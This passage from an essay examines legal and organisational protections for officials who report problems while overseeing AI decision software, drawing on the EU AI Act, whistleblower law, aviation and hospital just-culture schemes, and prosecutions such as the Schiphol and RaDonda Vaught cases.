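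The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, but the requirements for systems like the fraud software apply only from December 2027, so the software's provider probably does not have to report anything before then.

Neither article protects the overseer. Article 87 offers some protection by extending the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive forbids employers to retaliate against people who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported, and it covers freelancers. Once Article 26 applies, an officer who reports that the schedule makes proper oversight impossible could well be protected. But the directive covers only breaches of the law, not near misses in which nobody broke it. It also gives no general immunity for the reporter's own mistakes. An agency could claim that it was disciplining the officer for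 approving files unread and not for making the report, though it would have to prove that this was the real reason.

### Schemes for reporting AI problems

New channels for AI mostly follow the whistleblower model. In November 2025, the AI Office opened a confidential online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain employees of leading AI developers who warn of catastrophic risks or violations of that law. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's reporting template for the most powerful general-purpose models makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this reassures the company rather than its staff.

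American hospitals have something closer to just culture. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals report AI-related safety problems voluntarily and without identifying details, for example to patient safety organisations. A 2005 federal law keeps most of what hospitals prepare for these organisations out of court. No similar scheme seems to exist for people who oversee AI in benefits offices, banks or recruitment.

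### Prosecutors, courts and managers

An employer's promise not to punish an officer doesn't bind prosecutors. In December 1998, a crew taking off from Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport had to brake hard because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Nobody was hurt, but prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers. The case led to convictions but, in the end, no penalty. According to Dekker, Dutch controllers submitted about half as many incident reports after the prosecution.

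In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, overrode an automated medicine cabinet, took out the wrong drug and gave it to a patient, who died. She admitted the mistake immediately. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, and a judge sentenced her to three years of probation. The result of the substitution test is mixed. Nurses at the hospital often overrode the cabinet, so a colleague might well have done the same. But Vaught also missed a warning on the vial that most nurses would probably have read. Many nurses took the verdict as a reason to keep quiet about their own errors.

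Civil courts can also order an organisation to hand over documents, as in claims over defective products, and an internal promise of confidentiality may not prevent this. ASRS largely avoids the problem by removing names from reports, so NASA no longer has them to disclose. A benefits agency could do the same once it has analysed a report, but it should keep the system's logs, which an applicant may need as evidence. The protection should cover only what the officer wrote in the report, leaving other evidence of what happened available.

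Dekker's question of who draws the line is especially awkward in the benefits office, where the manager who set a two-minute schedule may also decide whether an officer was negligent. It would be fairer to give the decision to officers from another office and not tell them what happened to the applicant, so that the outcome doesn't influence them. The aviation regulation's outside complaints body is a useful second safeguard, as long as staff know it exists.

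### What the applicant gets

An applicant who went without income for three months may feel that an officer protected from punishment has escaped responsibility for the mistake. Denmark reduces this problem in health care by separating punishment from compensation. Patients can still complain about their treatment, and since 1992 a separate scheme has compensated many injured patients without requiring proof that anyone was at fault.

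The aviation rules allow organisations to use reports only to improve safety. If a benefits agency copied them too closely, applicants would have a real grievance. When an officer reported having upheld a false flag, the agency might be unable to use the report to repay the applicant. It should pass the case number to the payments team, who can restore the money and explain the mistake. The officer can't stay anonymous, since the applicant already has a letter with the officer's name on it, but the agency can still refuse to use the report as grounds for discipline.

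The protection should not extend to everyone involved. An officer who reports 47 unread approvals a day gives the agency a chance to change the schedule. A manager who receives that report every day for three months and leaves the target at 60 has disregarded an obvious risk, and the agency can discipline that manager without breaking its promise to the officer.
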